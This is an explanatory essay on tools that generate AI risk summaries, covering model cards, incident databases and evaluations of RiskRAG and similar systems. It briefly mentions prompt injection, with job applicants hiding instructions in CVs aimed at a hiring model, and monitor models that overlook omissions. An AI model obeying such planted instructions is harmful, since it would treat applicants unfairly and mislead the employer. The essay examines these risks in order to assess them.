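# Automated AI risk summaries and human ethical judgement

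## Model cards, incident databases and risk reviews

An automated AI risk summary lists the harms that an AI model, or one particular use of it, could cause. A program searches existing documents for passages relevant to the model. A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) then turns those passages into a short text, often with the risks in order of importance and a remedy for each. Research groups at IBM and Nokia, among others, have built such tools.

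People use automated risk summaries to help decide whether to adopt a model. Critics worry that someone who starts from a finished list of risks may never exercise ethical judgement, which involves noticing who could be harmed, imagining how, weighing what matters, making a decision and answering for it. Whether the tools displace that judgement depends partly on evidence and partly on how one defines ethical judgement. It helps to know what the tools draw on and how people assess risks without them.

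Suppose a developer at a medium-sized company wants a language model to help sort job applications. She can download a free model or pay an AI company for access to one. Before her company adopts either, someone has to do a risk review, which means finding the risks, weighing them and taking responsibility for the choice. Two kinds of published record can inform this review. Documents from a model's maker explain what the model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Incident databases are public collections of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm after organisations put them to work.

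Someone reviewing the risks of a hiring tool needs both model cards and incident reports. The model's maker knows the model but doesn't know how her company hires. A journalist covering a hiring scandal knows what happened to the applicants, but often can't find out which model the employer used. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) divides risks in much the same way, into model-specific risks, which come from a model's capabilities and limits, such as biases learned from its training data, and use-specific risks, which appear only in an application, such as bias against some attendees when a model transcribes an online meeting.

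### What the makers publish

A model card is a document that accompanies an AI model and describes its uses, tests, limits and risks. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) to standardise ethical reporting. The technical part of a complete card describes the model and how it was trained and tested, gives instructions for use, and states the version and licence. Another part, on consequences, covers intended uses, uses that the maker advises against, possible misuse, ethical considerations, risks and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the ethical considerations to include sensitive data, unintended uses and ways of reducing the risks. Regulators and large technology companies have endorsed the format, and on Hugging Face, one of the most popular sites for sharing AI models, a model's card is the page that visitors see first.

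Rao and colleagues examined a July 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face that held 765,973 repositories, each the folder of files that makes up one published model. Of these, 461,181 had a model card, and 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks. But 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of text in other cards. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 unique sections, or about one for every 170 cards.

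Some of the copying is probably innocent. Many repositories hold a modified version of somebody else's model, and the flaws of the original often carry over, so the original's warnings may still be true. They just can't cover whatever the modification changed. The figures also give an obscure student project the same weight as a model with millions of downloads, and popular models do have better cards. In an earlier analysis of 32,000 Hugging Face cards, which Rao and colleagues cite, Liang and colleagues found sections on risks and limitations in 17% of all cards and in 39% of the hundred most downloaded. So the developer's chances improve if she sticks to well-known models, though on those figures she would still more likely than not find nothing. (Both counts are now more than two years old, and the proportions may have moved.)

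If she pays for a leading company's model instead, she has the opposite problem. Each major model from these companies comes with a system card, a much longer report on its safety and capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. It came out on 1 September and is 212 pages long, including a four-page executive summary and a five-page table of contents.

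Much of the card concerns dangers that have little to do with hiring, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. Pages 70 to 76 cover bias. About three of them deal with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test for social stereotypes, and the rest with political even-handedness and elections. She would also benefit from reading the nine pages on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will process, because an applicant could hide some in a CV. But those pages are in a chapter on AI agents, among tests of coding and web browsing, so she will know they concern her only if she has already thought of dishonest applicants.

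Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that the model's own misbehaviour will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", but the card refers readers to a separate risk report from August for the discussion behind that change.

People who regularly read system cards have learned to skip parts of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz publishes long commentaries on the cards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, about an OpenAI card from November, Mowshowitz (2026) says he concentrates on what is new and important. He tries to skip material that a card has to include in case something goes wrong but that looks as expected. This is sensible for someone who has read all the previous cards, but a developer reading her first one doesn't yet know what to expect.

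Comparing two companies' models is even harder. In one week around the start of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reviewed the evidence released with them and found that the companies often test different things. Even where two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions of it, or give the model different tools and settings. So the developer could read two system cards in full and still not know which model treats job applicants more fairly.

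### How incident databases come together

Human editors compile the AI Incident Database, which a small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs on the model of the registers of failures long kept in aviation and computer security. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the editors' working definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." that implicates an AI system, so near misses are included. One early entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

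Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. An editor decides whether it describes an incident and, if it does, whether the database already has that incident. The editor then adds the report to the existing entry or opens a new one with its own number. Software helps a little with the matching. A 2022 post on the AI Incident Database blog describes a neural network that takes any text and returns the most similar incidents, which the editors were using to catch duplicates.

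Editors of incident databases can find it hard to decide what counts as a single incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty component entered the process, and the harm went on for years, with some families losing their children to foster care. Editors could record this as one incident or as one for each family. Robotaxis raise a similar difficulty, since the same car can make the same mistake on many streets. A recommendation algorithm may also harm thousands of people slightly, without any of them being able to identify the harm. The editors record harms to society at large, but Paeth and colleagues regard such harms as perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

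Detailed annotation takes still more labour. In 2024 the database had over 750 incidents, based on more than 3,000 reports. Researchers had classified 214 of the incidents by type of harm under one scheme, and 188 by technical cause under another.

By mid-November 2026 the incident numbers on the front page of the AI Incident Database had reached 1828, which is close to the total but not an exact count. The rate of growth depends on what the editors choose to look into. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that a cluster of these came from Kosovo because reports of manipulated videos around an election there had prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place. One of the 148 incidents, an allegation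 that a company's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants for employers, would be directly useful to the developer. Atherton filed it with four others under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, compared with 27 under scams and impersonation.

The other large collection works almost without people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, new entries have gone through these steps since November 2024:

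1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it by topic. The monitor takes the events with AI tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article within an event separately, and if most of the articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
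4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles, each from a different news outlet, which the program selects by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
5. The program compares the new summary with the existing ones, and o3-mini judges whether any of the ten closest belongs with it.

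No editor is involved at any point in this sequence, and the OECD warns that it does not independently verify what the news articles report. A tool that draws on the monitor would therefore be summarising a language model's summary of three news stories.

In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AIM* website, which carries the monitor's entries, listed about 19,027 incidents and hazards, up from the 17,048 or so that the OECD displayed two months earlier. That is an increase of roughly 34 entries a day, close to the daily figure of 30 in one part of the methodology page but well above the 10 in another.

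The monitor is thus about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but not all of its entries record harm that has happened. The OECD uses "incident" for events in which harm has happened and "hazard" for those that could plausibly lead to it, and the total includes both. On 12 November the monitor added an Indian contract for surveillance satellites as a hazard. The next day it added another hazard, a report in which the US Federal Reserve named AI as the leading risk to financial stability, and an incident from Spain, where a political party had circulated an AI-generated photograph of an opponent. These may be worth knowing about, but they are not accidents of the kind an aviation register lists.

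The distinction between edited and automatic collections is also becoming less clear. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that feeds the AI Incident Database's reports to language models, which classify them under five schemes without manual review.

### Reviewing a model by hand

In a large organisation, a risk review involves several people. *Usage Governance Advisor*, by Daly, Tirupathi and colleagues, lists business owners, risk officers and ethics officers among those who approve an AI system for a specific use. IBM's *Setting up an AI use case*, a help page for its governance software, describes how a user registers the intended use, which then goes through risk assessment and approval using questionnaires and workflows. In a small firm, one person may do nearly all of this work.

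In an unaided review, which uses no generated summary or AI suggestions, the developer typically starts by writing down what the system will do, who will operate it and whose applications it will read. She collects the model card or system card and looks for similar past incidents. She uses these, and what she and her colleagues know about hiring, to list possible harms, including any that no document mentions. For example, the model might mark down CVs with gaps in them, and so penalise people who had been ill or had stayed at home with children. She then weighs how likely and how bad each harm is, who would bear it, and what the company gains. She proposes safeguards, perhaps having a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications every week. A risk officer or a manager approves the use, refuses it, or sends it back with questions, and whoever signs should expect to explain the decision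 if it goes wrong.

Most of this work is slow. At two minutes a page, reading Anthropic's system card once takes seven hours. At a minute an entry, reading the OECD monitor takes 317 hours, or about eight working weeks, during which nearly two thousand more entries would arrive. The risks also depend on the use, and Rao and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act emphasizes evaluating AI systems in the context of their use. A company that puts one model to a dozen uses therefore needs more than one review.

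*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) explains why searching an incident database by model or vendor name works badly. Incidents involving a widely used model come from many unrelated applications, and most are irrelevant to any given plan. The most instructive incident may involve a different model used for the same purpose. Reviewers need to compare intended uses, but incident reports seldom state them, since they describe what went wrong and leave out what the system was supposed to do. In an earlier project, people worked out the systems' goals by hand. Kornilova and colleagues call this approach time-consuming and speculative, and argue for continuous machine matching in place of a one-time manual search.

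Kornilova works for Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the database, so this is partly an argument for her employer's product. Her co-authors, however, are the database's founder and its lead editor, who know better than most how long the manual work takes. The difficulty they describe is also easy to confirm, because the developer could search the database for the name of her chosen model and never find the allegation about secretly scored applicants.

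Rao and colleagues cite research in which even practitioners and researchers who know AI well found it hard to anticipate a system's risks. A tool might therefore help even a reviewer who has plenty of time, if it showed her a harm she would not have thought of.

Most of the tools that draw on these records use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program searches a collection of documents for the passages most relevant to a request, and a language model writes its answer from those passages. The model is less likely to invent information this way than when it relies on its training alone. RiskRAG, built by Rao and colleagues, applies the method to the 2,672 unique risk sections from Hugging Face and 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

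## How a retrieval system writes a risk summary

RiskRAG takes a description of an AI model and returns a risk summary. Before building it, Rao and colleagues tried to find out what developers want from such a document. They read eight papers on model documentation, then held 40-minute sessions with 16 AI developers, half of them from industry and half from universities. Each developer looked at a draft and said whether they would use the model for a chatbot that answers questions about applicants' CVs and helps to filter them. After five rounds of sessions, Rao and colleagues settled on five design requirements. A risk summary should:

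1. provide different types of risk that are specific to the model;
2. present them in a structured way that is easy to understand;
3. put them in the context of real-world uses;
4. offer remedies that people can act on;
5. put the risks in order of priority.

The developers wanted summaries they could read quickly. One said that few people will get through a whole section of text, because "people have short attention spans". Another wanted to see at a glance which three of six risks were the major ones. That request is reasonable, but it means the tool does some of the weighing that developers would do themselves in an unaided review. Rao and colleagues consulted only developers at this stage, not job applicants whose CVs such a chatbot might filter.

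### Finding similar models and incidents

RiskRAG lists a model's risks without testing the model. It relies on the assumption that similar models have similar flaws, as models with shared training data or a common ancestor often do. For example, DistilBERT is a language model derived from Google's BERT, and both models' cards mention similar biases about gender and race.

The program therefore uses the new model's description as a query and looks for the closest matches among its model cards and incidents. To compare texts, it turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate AI model computes in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

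cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the query, and d is the embedding of a card's model description or of an incident. To get q · d, the program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the embeddings' lengths, each the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (3, 4) and a card is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A card at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the program would skip it.

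The program keeps the k most similar cards and the k most similar incidents, and takes the sections on risks from those cards. Rao and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 for k and settled on 10, since 15 gave long lists and 5 covered fewer risks. They also compared three modern embedding models with tf-idf, an older method that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. Tf-idf did about as well on their automatic measures, but when they read the results for ten popular models, they preferred the embedding model Linq-Embed-Mistral. For DistilBERT, tf-idf had mainly found biases, while Linq-Embed-Mistral also found poor performance on text that was not in English or came from unfamiliar fields.

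Matching incidents is harder because many reports never name the model. One report that does name it is about explicit chatbots that people allegedly built with Meta's Llama, and the program linked it to versions of Llama and also to other text generators. Another report is about an AI tool that allegedly altered a conference speaker's photograph inappropriately. The program linked it to several models that turn one image into another, although nothing in the match shows that any of them was responsible. So when a risk summary marks a risk as having caused real harm, the harm may have come from a different model that does the same kind of work. This is still useful to a reviewer, as long as she doesn't read it as a record of the model she is reviewing.

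This stage depends entirely on the description. Rao and colleagues point out that an image generator whose training data included explicit images needs warnings that one trained without them does not, and report that RiskRAG distinguishes between such models. Presumably it can do so only if the description includes some information about the training data. Many repositories on Hugging Face have no model card, so somebody would have to write a description before the program could search.

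### Rewriting and sorting the risks

The program now has up to twenty passages, written in different styles. It passes them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which extracts the risks. One passage may yield several risks or none. GPT-4o writes each risk as a verb, an object and an explanation, as in "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions". It should also drop risks that don't apply to the new model and adapt the others. For example, if the card for a similar model includes a warning about neglecting cultures that use languages other than English, and the new model was trained on Chinese text, GPT-4o should change "English" to "Chinese".

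A prompt in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) shows how a tool's designers can word such an instruction. It instructs a later OpenAI model to give a verb, an object and a category of risk, using fewer than ten words for the risk itself. The prompt includes "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good answer and "Creates bias in the system" as a bad one. The good answer is specific enough to suggest a test, since a developer could submit the same CV under two names. RiskRAG's own examples are not always so specific. With "violates fairness in recruitment by giving false positive results", the developer has to work out which applicants would lose out, and the format has no fixed place for that information.

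GPT-4o then gives each risk two labels from a taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. One label records whether the risk arises in the model's own capabilities, in people's interaction with it, or in society more broadly (the "systemic" layer). The other records the type of harm, such as misinformation or malicious use. The risk about inappropriate suggestions falls under human interaction, and under information and safety harms. Risks that GPT-4o extracted from incidents are also marked as having led to real harm.

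The program produces remedies in a similar way, but only from model cards. GPT-4o writes them in the same format and attaches each one to the risks it could reduce. For the risk about inappropriate suggestions, the remedy is to filter the model's outputs. A risk that the program found in an incident report therefore gets a remedy only if a similar model's card recommends one that fits.

### Imagining the uses

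RiskRAG generates likely uses for a model with a separate program, rather than asking the developer what she wants the model for. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues presented this program in *ExploreGen* (2024). They gave a language model a list of 46 domains to cover, because without one it would mostly have produced the best-known uses. Forty of the domains came from the EU's AI Act and its amendments, and the other six came from a session with eight members of their research group.

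ExploreGen describes each use in five parts: the domain, the purpose, the capability, who runs the system and who is subject to it. In one use of facial recognition, the domain is education, the purpose is to track attendance, the capability is matching faces against a database, schools run the system and students are subject to it. RiskRAG's format leaves out the victims, and this description partly makes up for that by including the people affected. The language model also sorts the uses into existing, upcoming and unlikely, and the program discards the unlikely ones.

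For RiskRAG, Rao and colleagues had ExploreGen order the uses by likelihood and kept the first four. This is a slightly odd way to use it, because Herdel and colleagues wanted to uncover uses that people overlook. About 12% of the uses they generated for facial recognition did not turn up in their search of three million research papers, and keeping only the four most likely uses probably removes most of these. The hiring developer's use may still be covered, because Rao and colleagues mention "enhancing job matching" as a use for a text generator. Someone who wanted the same model to draft decisions on asylum claims would more likely have to work out the risks themselves.

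### Putting the risks in order

GPT-4o maps each risk to the uses it is relevant to, and the program ranks the risks by how many uses they map to. Rao and colleagues assume that a risk affecting more uses has a greater potential impact. Risks that have already caused harm in a recorded incident also get higher priority. For this reason, "violates privacy rights by disclosing sensitive personal data" ranks above "replicates inherent biases in data" in one of their examples.

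Rao and colleagues state this rule in words and give no weights. One simple way to write it down would be:

priority = n + w × h

where n is the number of uses, h is 1 if there has been an incident and 0 if there hasn't, and w is how much an incident counts. Suppose the four likely uses of a text generator are summarising news, answering customers' emails, sorting job applications and summarising patients' records. The risks and all the numbers in this table are invented.

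| Invented risk | Uses (n) | Past incident? | Priority if w = 1 | Priority if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates facts by filling gaps in its source | 4 | No | 4 | 4 |
| Disadvantages non-native speakers by misreading their English | 2 | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Omits a dangerous drug allergy by shortening a patient's record | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |

If one incident counts as much as one extra use, misstated facts rank first, but if it counts as much as three, the risk to non-native speakers ranks first. At exactly two, they tie. Rao and colleagues' wording of the rule allows either order.

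The allergy ranks last for any positive weight, although a single omission could kill a patient. Neither of the rule's two factors measures how severe a harm is. Even a recorded death would raise the allergy's score only to 1 + w, still below the 2 + w for the risk to non-native speakers. The allergy could overtake that risk only by applying to more uses, which makes little sense as a requirement for a danger specific to medicine.

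Rao and colleagues describe the rule as a simple and practical first method, and say that measuring the impact of risks is still an open research problem. They also acknowledge that it could give too much attention to some risks if the incident database is biased, and suggest drawing on several databases. That would help with the incident mark but not with severity. (A critic could add that any such ranking is already an ethical choice.)

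The order of the risks matters more when developers read only part of the list. A developer who stops after the first five of 25 entries, for example, will miss the allergy further down. The finished document shows the example uses, a matrix of risks by use, and the remedies. Rao and colleagues intend the summary as a starting point, and expect developers to delete what is irrelevant and add what is missing. They also ran RiskRAG on four little-known models whose own cards had no section on risks, and it produced 21, 25, 21 and 19 risks.

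### Tools that read the model's own documents

RiskRAG relies mostly on what people have written about other models. An earlier system, CardGen, uses what the developers wrote about the model itself. Its sources are the research paper that introduced the model and the README, the introductory file in its code repository. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, set out to complete whole model cards, so risks are only a small part of the output. CardGen answers 31 questions in seven sections, and for each question it follows these steps:

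1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It reads the section headings of the paper and the README, and picks the sections most likely to contain the answer.
3. It makes up an answer from its general knowledge. The program doesn't show this to anyone, but uses it as the query to search the chosen sections.
4. The language model writes the real answer from the passages that match best.

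Searching with a made-up answer works because a passage that contains the answer usually resembles another answer more than it resembles a question. The program then joins the answers into a card, typically of more than 4,000 words. For the question about bias, risks and limitations, the prompt tells the language model to act as a "practical ethicist". But the language model is given only the developers' own paper and README, so if the developers never considered how their model would treat job applicants, the card is unlikely to cover it. RiskRAG can make the opposite mistake and attribute to a model a flaw that only related models have.

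Rao and colleagues raise two objections to CardGen. Many models on Hugging Face have no paper or code repository for it to read, and it writes risk sections in the same free-text style that earlier researchers had criticised.

Two other papers continue this work. *MetaGAI* (2026) offers a larger benchmark for testing generated cards, on the grounds that existing ones were too small and covered too little. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) presents two tools. MCTidy moves the contents of an existing card into standard sections, and MCGenie writes a new card from the files in a repository.

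NVIDIA offers a similar commercial tool, a model card generator. A user enters a web address or uploads a file, and the program splits the material into documentation, configuration files and code. It searches each kind separately and reorders the passages it finds by relevance. A language model then fills in a template, using style guides on what belongs in each field. The result is an overview and four "subcards" on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security, which the user can edit before downloading. Companies can replace the template or the guides with their own. Oracle has built the toolkit into its cloud service.

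NVIDIA says that when its program lacks information, it writes "not found" and leaves the gap for a person to fill instead of guessing. This would be valuable in a risk summary, because a visible gap prompts somebody to think about it, but the company's own test casts some doubt on the claim. When NVIDIA removed the documentation and left only code and configuration files, the program still filled in 61% of the fields. It was right on 28% of the fields that the testers could verify. Even if they counted every "not found" as a wrong answer, many of the completed fields were probably wrong.

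### Tools that start from the intended use

For the hiring developer, the most serious limitation of all these systems is that she can't tell them about her plan. IBM's Usage Governance Advisor, by contrast, starts with a few sentences from the user describing the intended use. Daly and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice. A language model uses the description to fill in a compliance questionnaire, with questions such as whether personal information is involved, and the user checks the answers. A language model then connects the answers to risks and rates each risk's severity as high, medium or low.

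IBM's system therefore includes severity, which RiskRAG's rule leaves out, but a language model rates it. Daly and colleagues print an example in which the training data includes personal information. The model's output is "Medium", with an explanation that it has no details about the nature of the information or the context, which could make the risk greater. Someone at the company could probably have supplied those details quickly, but a reviewer who reads only the label won't know they are missing.

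The system then recommends a model from the company's inventory. For each safety benchmark, it converts a model's result to 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the model is above, at or below the average of a reference group. It combines these scores into one number, using weights from the company's policy. So at this step, people at the company decide how much each risk counts, and an auditor could ask them why. The remedies include software filters and actions for staff, such as asking the model's maker to demonstrate its limitations. Nobody can mark a risk as resolved until someone has carried out and documented the remedy. As Daly and colleagues describe in a shorter paper, the system stores its results for audits and future recommendations.

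IBM has also released a related open-source tool, described in *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026). The user enters a use of AI and chooses one of nine published lists of AI risks. A language model picks the risks that apply, and the user reviews them. Clicking on a risk brings up its definition, related risks from other lists, and possible controls and tests. The choice of list matters a good deal because the program can pick only risks that are on it, although users can load their own list. The toolkit is now called AI Atlas Nexus, and its page of that name also describes a function that grades the severity of a use's risks, with prompts that IBM took from the ExploreGen paper.

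LITMUS, another IBM system, checks one risk at a time (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026). It starts with a claim that combines a use and a risk, for example that unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice-command system. The program breaks this into smaller claims, searches the web for evidence for and against each, and estimates how likely each is to be true given that evidence. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, the verdict is "supporting". Otherwise it is "contradicting", even if the search found too little evidence to decide, so a new risk can get the same verdict as a refuted one. LITMUS does not estimate how likely or how bad the harm would be. Tirupathi and colleagues say that two equally informed experts can disagree about whether a risk applies, because the answer depends partly on values, and they leave that part to people.

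A retrieval system can also start from incidents and match them with the developer's plan. The case study by Kornilova and colleagues describes how Trustible fills in the purposes that incident reports leave out. A language model reads each report and writes a plausible statement of the AI system's purpose, as someone might have written it before the incident. It writes a similar statement for each entry in a company's inventory of AI uses, leaving out details such as data handling and review status. The program then compares the embeddings of these statements. RiskRAG, by contrast, compares a model's description with an account of a failure, which are rather different kinds of text.

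Trustible's method can show a company an incident in which a coding assistant reproduced unlicensed code, even if the company plans to use a different assistant. It would probably turn the allegation about secretly scored job applicants into something like "scores job applicants for employers", and the hiring developer would see it without knowing any company's name. She would need to disclose only her system's purpose, which helps because companies often keep parts of their plans confidential. Kornilova and colleagues warn that the language model may misstate a purpose, and that finding no matching incident doesn't mean there is no risk, because the database favours events that attracted media or academic attention.

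RiskLens goes further and makes the matching rule explicit. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, have GPT-4o describe each product and each of 2,034 past incidents by the same eight features, such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. The program scores an incident's relevance to a product as follows:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β × similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature, and 0 otherwise. The βs are weights, "similarity" is the cosine similarity of the two texts, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. By default, the user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with scenarios of how something similar could happen in her product. Likelihood, harmfulness and urgency have separate ratings, which she can change. An omitted drug allergy could therefore get a high harmfulness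 rating even if it applied to only one use, provided that the system retrieved a relevant incident.

Unlike RiskRAG's rule, this one has definite weights, but they are based on another language model's ratings. GPT-4o rated 50,000 product-incident pairs on six criteria, and Tang and colleagues adjusted the weights until the formula nearly reproduced those ratings. They later asked 21 people familiar with AI to try the system, and used their comments to add 13 features, including the vulnerable groups affected. The original eight features recorded who would use a product, but not who else it might harm.

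## What the summaries get wrong and leave out

A risk summary can include a false risk, which doesn't apply to the model or its use, miss a risk that does apply, or give a real risk the wrong weight, for example by putting a serious harm near the bottom of the list. For the hiring developer, a false risk mostly wastes time, because she has to look into it before she can delete it. A missing risk could lead to applicants losing their chance of a job, and nothing in the summary would alert her to it.

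### RiskRAG against popular model cards

Risk summaries are hard to test because nobody has a complete list of any model's risks to compare them with. Rao and colleagues used good model cards as a substitute. They took the most downloaded tenth of their unique cards, assuming that popular models have better documentation, and read 30 of them as a check. They used GPT-4o to split the risk sections into individual risks and dropped the cards that had none, which left 215. They then gave RiskRAG only each model's description and counted how many of the risks on the model's card it found.

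Two people rarely describe a risk in the same words, so a match did not have to be exact. Rao and colleagues accepted any pair that scored above 0.6 on BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meanings of two texts. (They chose this threshold by judging sample pairs themselves.) They then calculated two figures:

recall = matching risks / all risks on the model's card

precision = matching risks / all risks that RiskRAG returned

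With ten similar cards and RiskRAG's final embedding model, recall was 0.75 and precision was 0.20. So for a card that listed 12 risks, RiskRAG would typically list 45, including 9 of the 12. The last two columns of this table apply the measured figures to that hypothetical card.

| Similar cards used | Recall | Precision | Risks recovered, out of 12 | Risks returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 8.5 | 27 |
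| 10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 9 | 45 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 9.4 | 62 |

Going from 5 cards to 15 more than doubles the length of the list and recovers less than one extra risk.

The 36 unmatched risks in the middle row may still be valid, since Rao and colleagues point out that even popular cards are incomplete. The card for Google's flan-t5-large, a text generator, mentions biased training data and harmful or explicit output. RiskRAG added plausible risks such as misinformation, unsupported languages and malicious use. The researchers read the results for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the risks relevant. Some of the others repeated the same risk in slightly different words. The researchers also note that the test stopped before GPT-4o had filtered out irrelevant risks.

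Rao and colleagues' point that the cards are incomplete is a good defence of the low precision, but it weakens the recall figure. If the cards leave out real risks, RiskRAG recovered three quarters of the risks developers wrote down, and its recall of the models' actual risks is unknown. The later filtering step is harder to assess because they give no precision figure for finished summaries, and a filter can remove true risks as well as false ones.

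The word-counting method, tf-idf, had almost the same figures for ten cards, with a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.21. Perhaps popular cards repeat the same familiar warnings in similar language, so almost any sensible search finds them. In that case, a good score is weak evidence that RiskRAG would find an unusual risk.

Rao and colleagues also rated how relevant the risks were for eight models, four they knew well and four obscure ones. The average was 4.75 out of 5. However, they were rating their own tool, and they say they could not recruit enough outside experts for a large study. The rating also penalises only false risks, so a summary with five sensible entries could score 5 out of 5 while leaving out twenty others.

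Rao and colleagues report one clear error. RiskRAG produced a warning that a model "generates disinformation by creating misleading or false images", although the model takes in images and outputs only text. The warning may have come from an image generator's model card, or from an incident involving an image generator. Such errors became rarer when the prompt emphasised the type of model and its inputs and outputs. Rao and colleagues consider the remaining errors a limited danger because developers are expected to correct the summary, but this depends on developers noticing the errors.

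### Whether newer models summarise more faithfully

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about false images. The 2026 research on summarising mostly covers other kinds of documents, such as medical records and long reports, so it is only indirect evidence about risk summaries.

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The main fault in all three models' summaries was statements that the trial records did not support. Adding retrieval from a database of medical research produced a statistically significant but small improvement of 0.013 on an automatic measure of faithfulness. Retrieval reduces invention, as RiskRAG's designers hoped, but perhaps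 not by much.

With long documents, omissions seem to be the bigger problem. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) measured what share of the key factual claims each model's summaries included. GPT-5 included 90%, while the next best commercial models included 71%. Most models scored lower on this measure than on precision, so they left out more than they made up. GPT-5's coverage also fell for documents of 64,000 tokens, which is very roughly 50,000 words. A 212-page system card is probably longer than that. Stronger models released since GPT-5 may well leave out less.

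*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the idea that summarising is a solved problem. People compared human summaries with those of five recent models from different companies, and the differences in informativeness and faithfulness were statistically significant for every model. As an extra check, the researchers asked each model to write an abstract of their unpublished paper, which the models could not have seen in training, and listed the errors they found.

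Incident reports may be especially hard for models to summarise, because they often describe things that nobody expected. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models on true facts and on invented or altered ones. Small and medium-sized models added unsupported information about twice as often when the facts were not true. In one case, the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, despite instructions to keep every value unchanged. A model that did this with an incident report could replace a strange failure with a more familiar one. Results for large models were generally stable, however, which suggests that a company can avoid much of this problem by paying for a larger model.

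Rao and colleagues propose that a second AI agent could verify the risks. This should help with false risks, because the agent can compare each risk with its source passage. To find a missing risk, the agent would have to notice something that isn't in the summary, and designers don't always ask for that. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a language model that checks AI-written clinical notes in a working product. Its original instructions said that information missing from a note was not an error and that the model must not flag it.

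Even when researchers ask models to judge coverage, the models can do it badly. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared language models' ratings of summaries with people's. For coverage of long government reports, the correlation was 0.02 at best, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. BLANC, an older automatic measure, reached 0.58. A second agent might therefore approve a summary that was accurate but left out half of the important risks.

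### What the records leave out

Even a perfectly faithful summary has the gaps of its sources, because no language model can extract a warning from a card that doesn't contain one. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined the same Hugging Face snapshot that RiskRAG used and found that most of the duplicated risk sections were unedited template text. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left in place the template's default request for information about risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of all the cards on the site, contained substantive risk information, and even these included statements such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion".

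The catalog also shows which subjects developers neglect. Rao and colleagues sorted 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards into seven categories. They did the same with 967 risks that researchers had identified in academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 events from the AI Incident Database. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the developers' mentions, and technical failures and limitations another 37%. Those two categories covered 51% of the incidents, so developers were right to worry about them. The other five categories looked like this:

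| Type of risk | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
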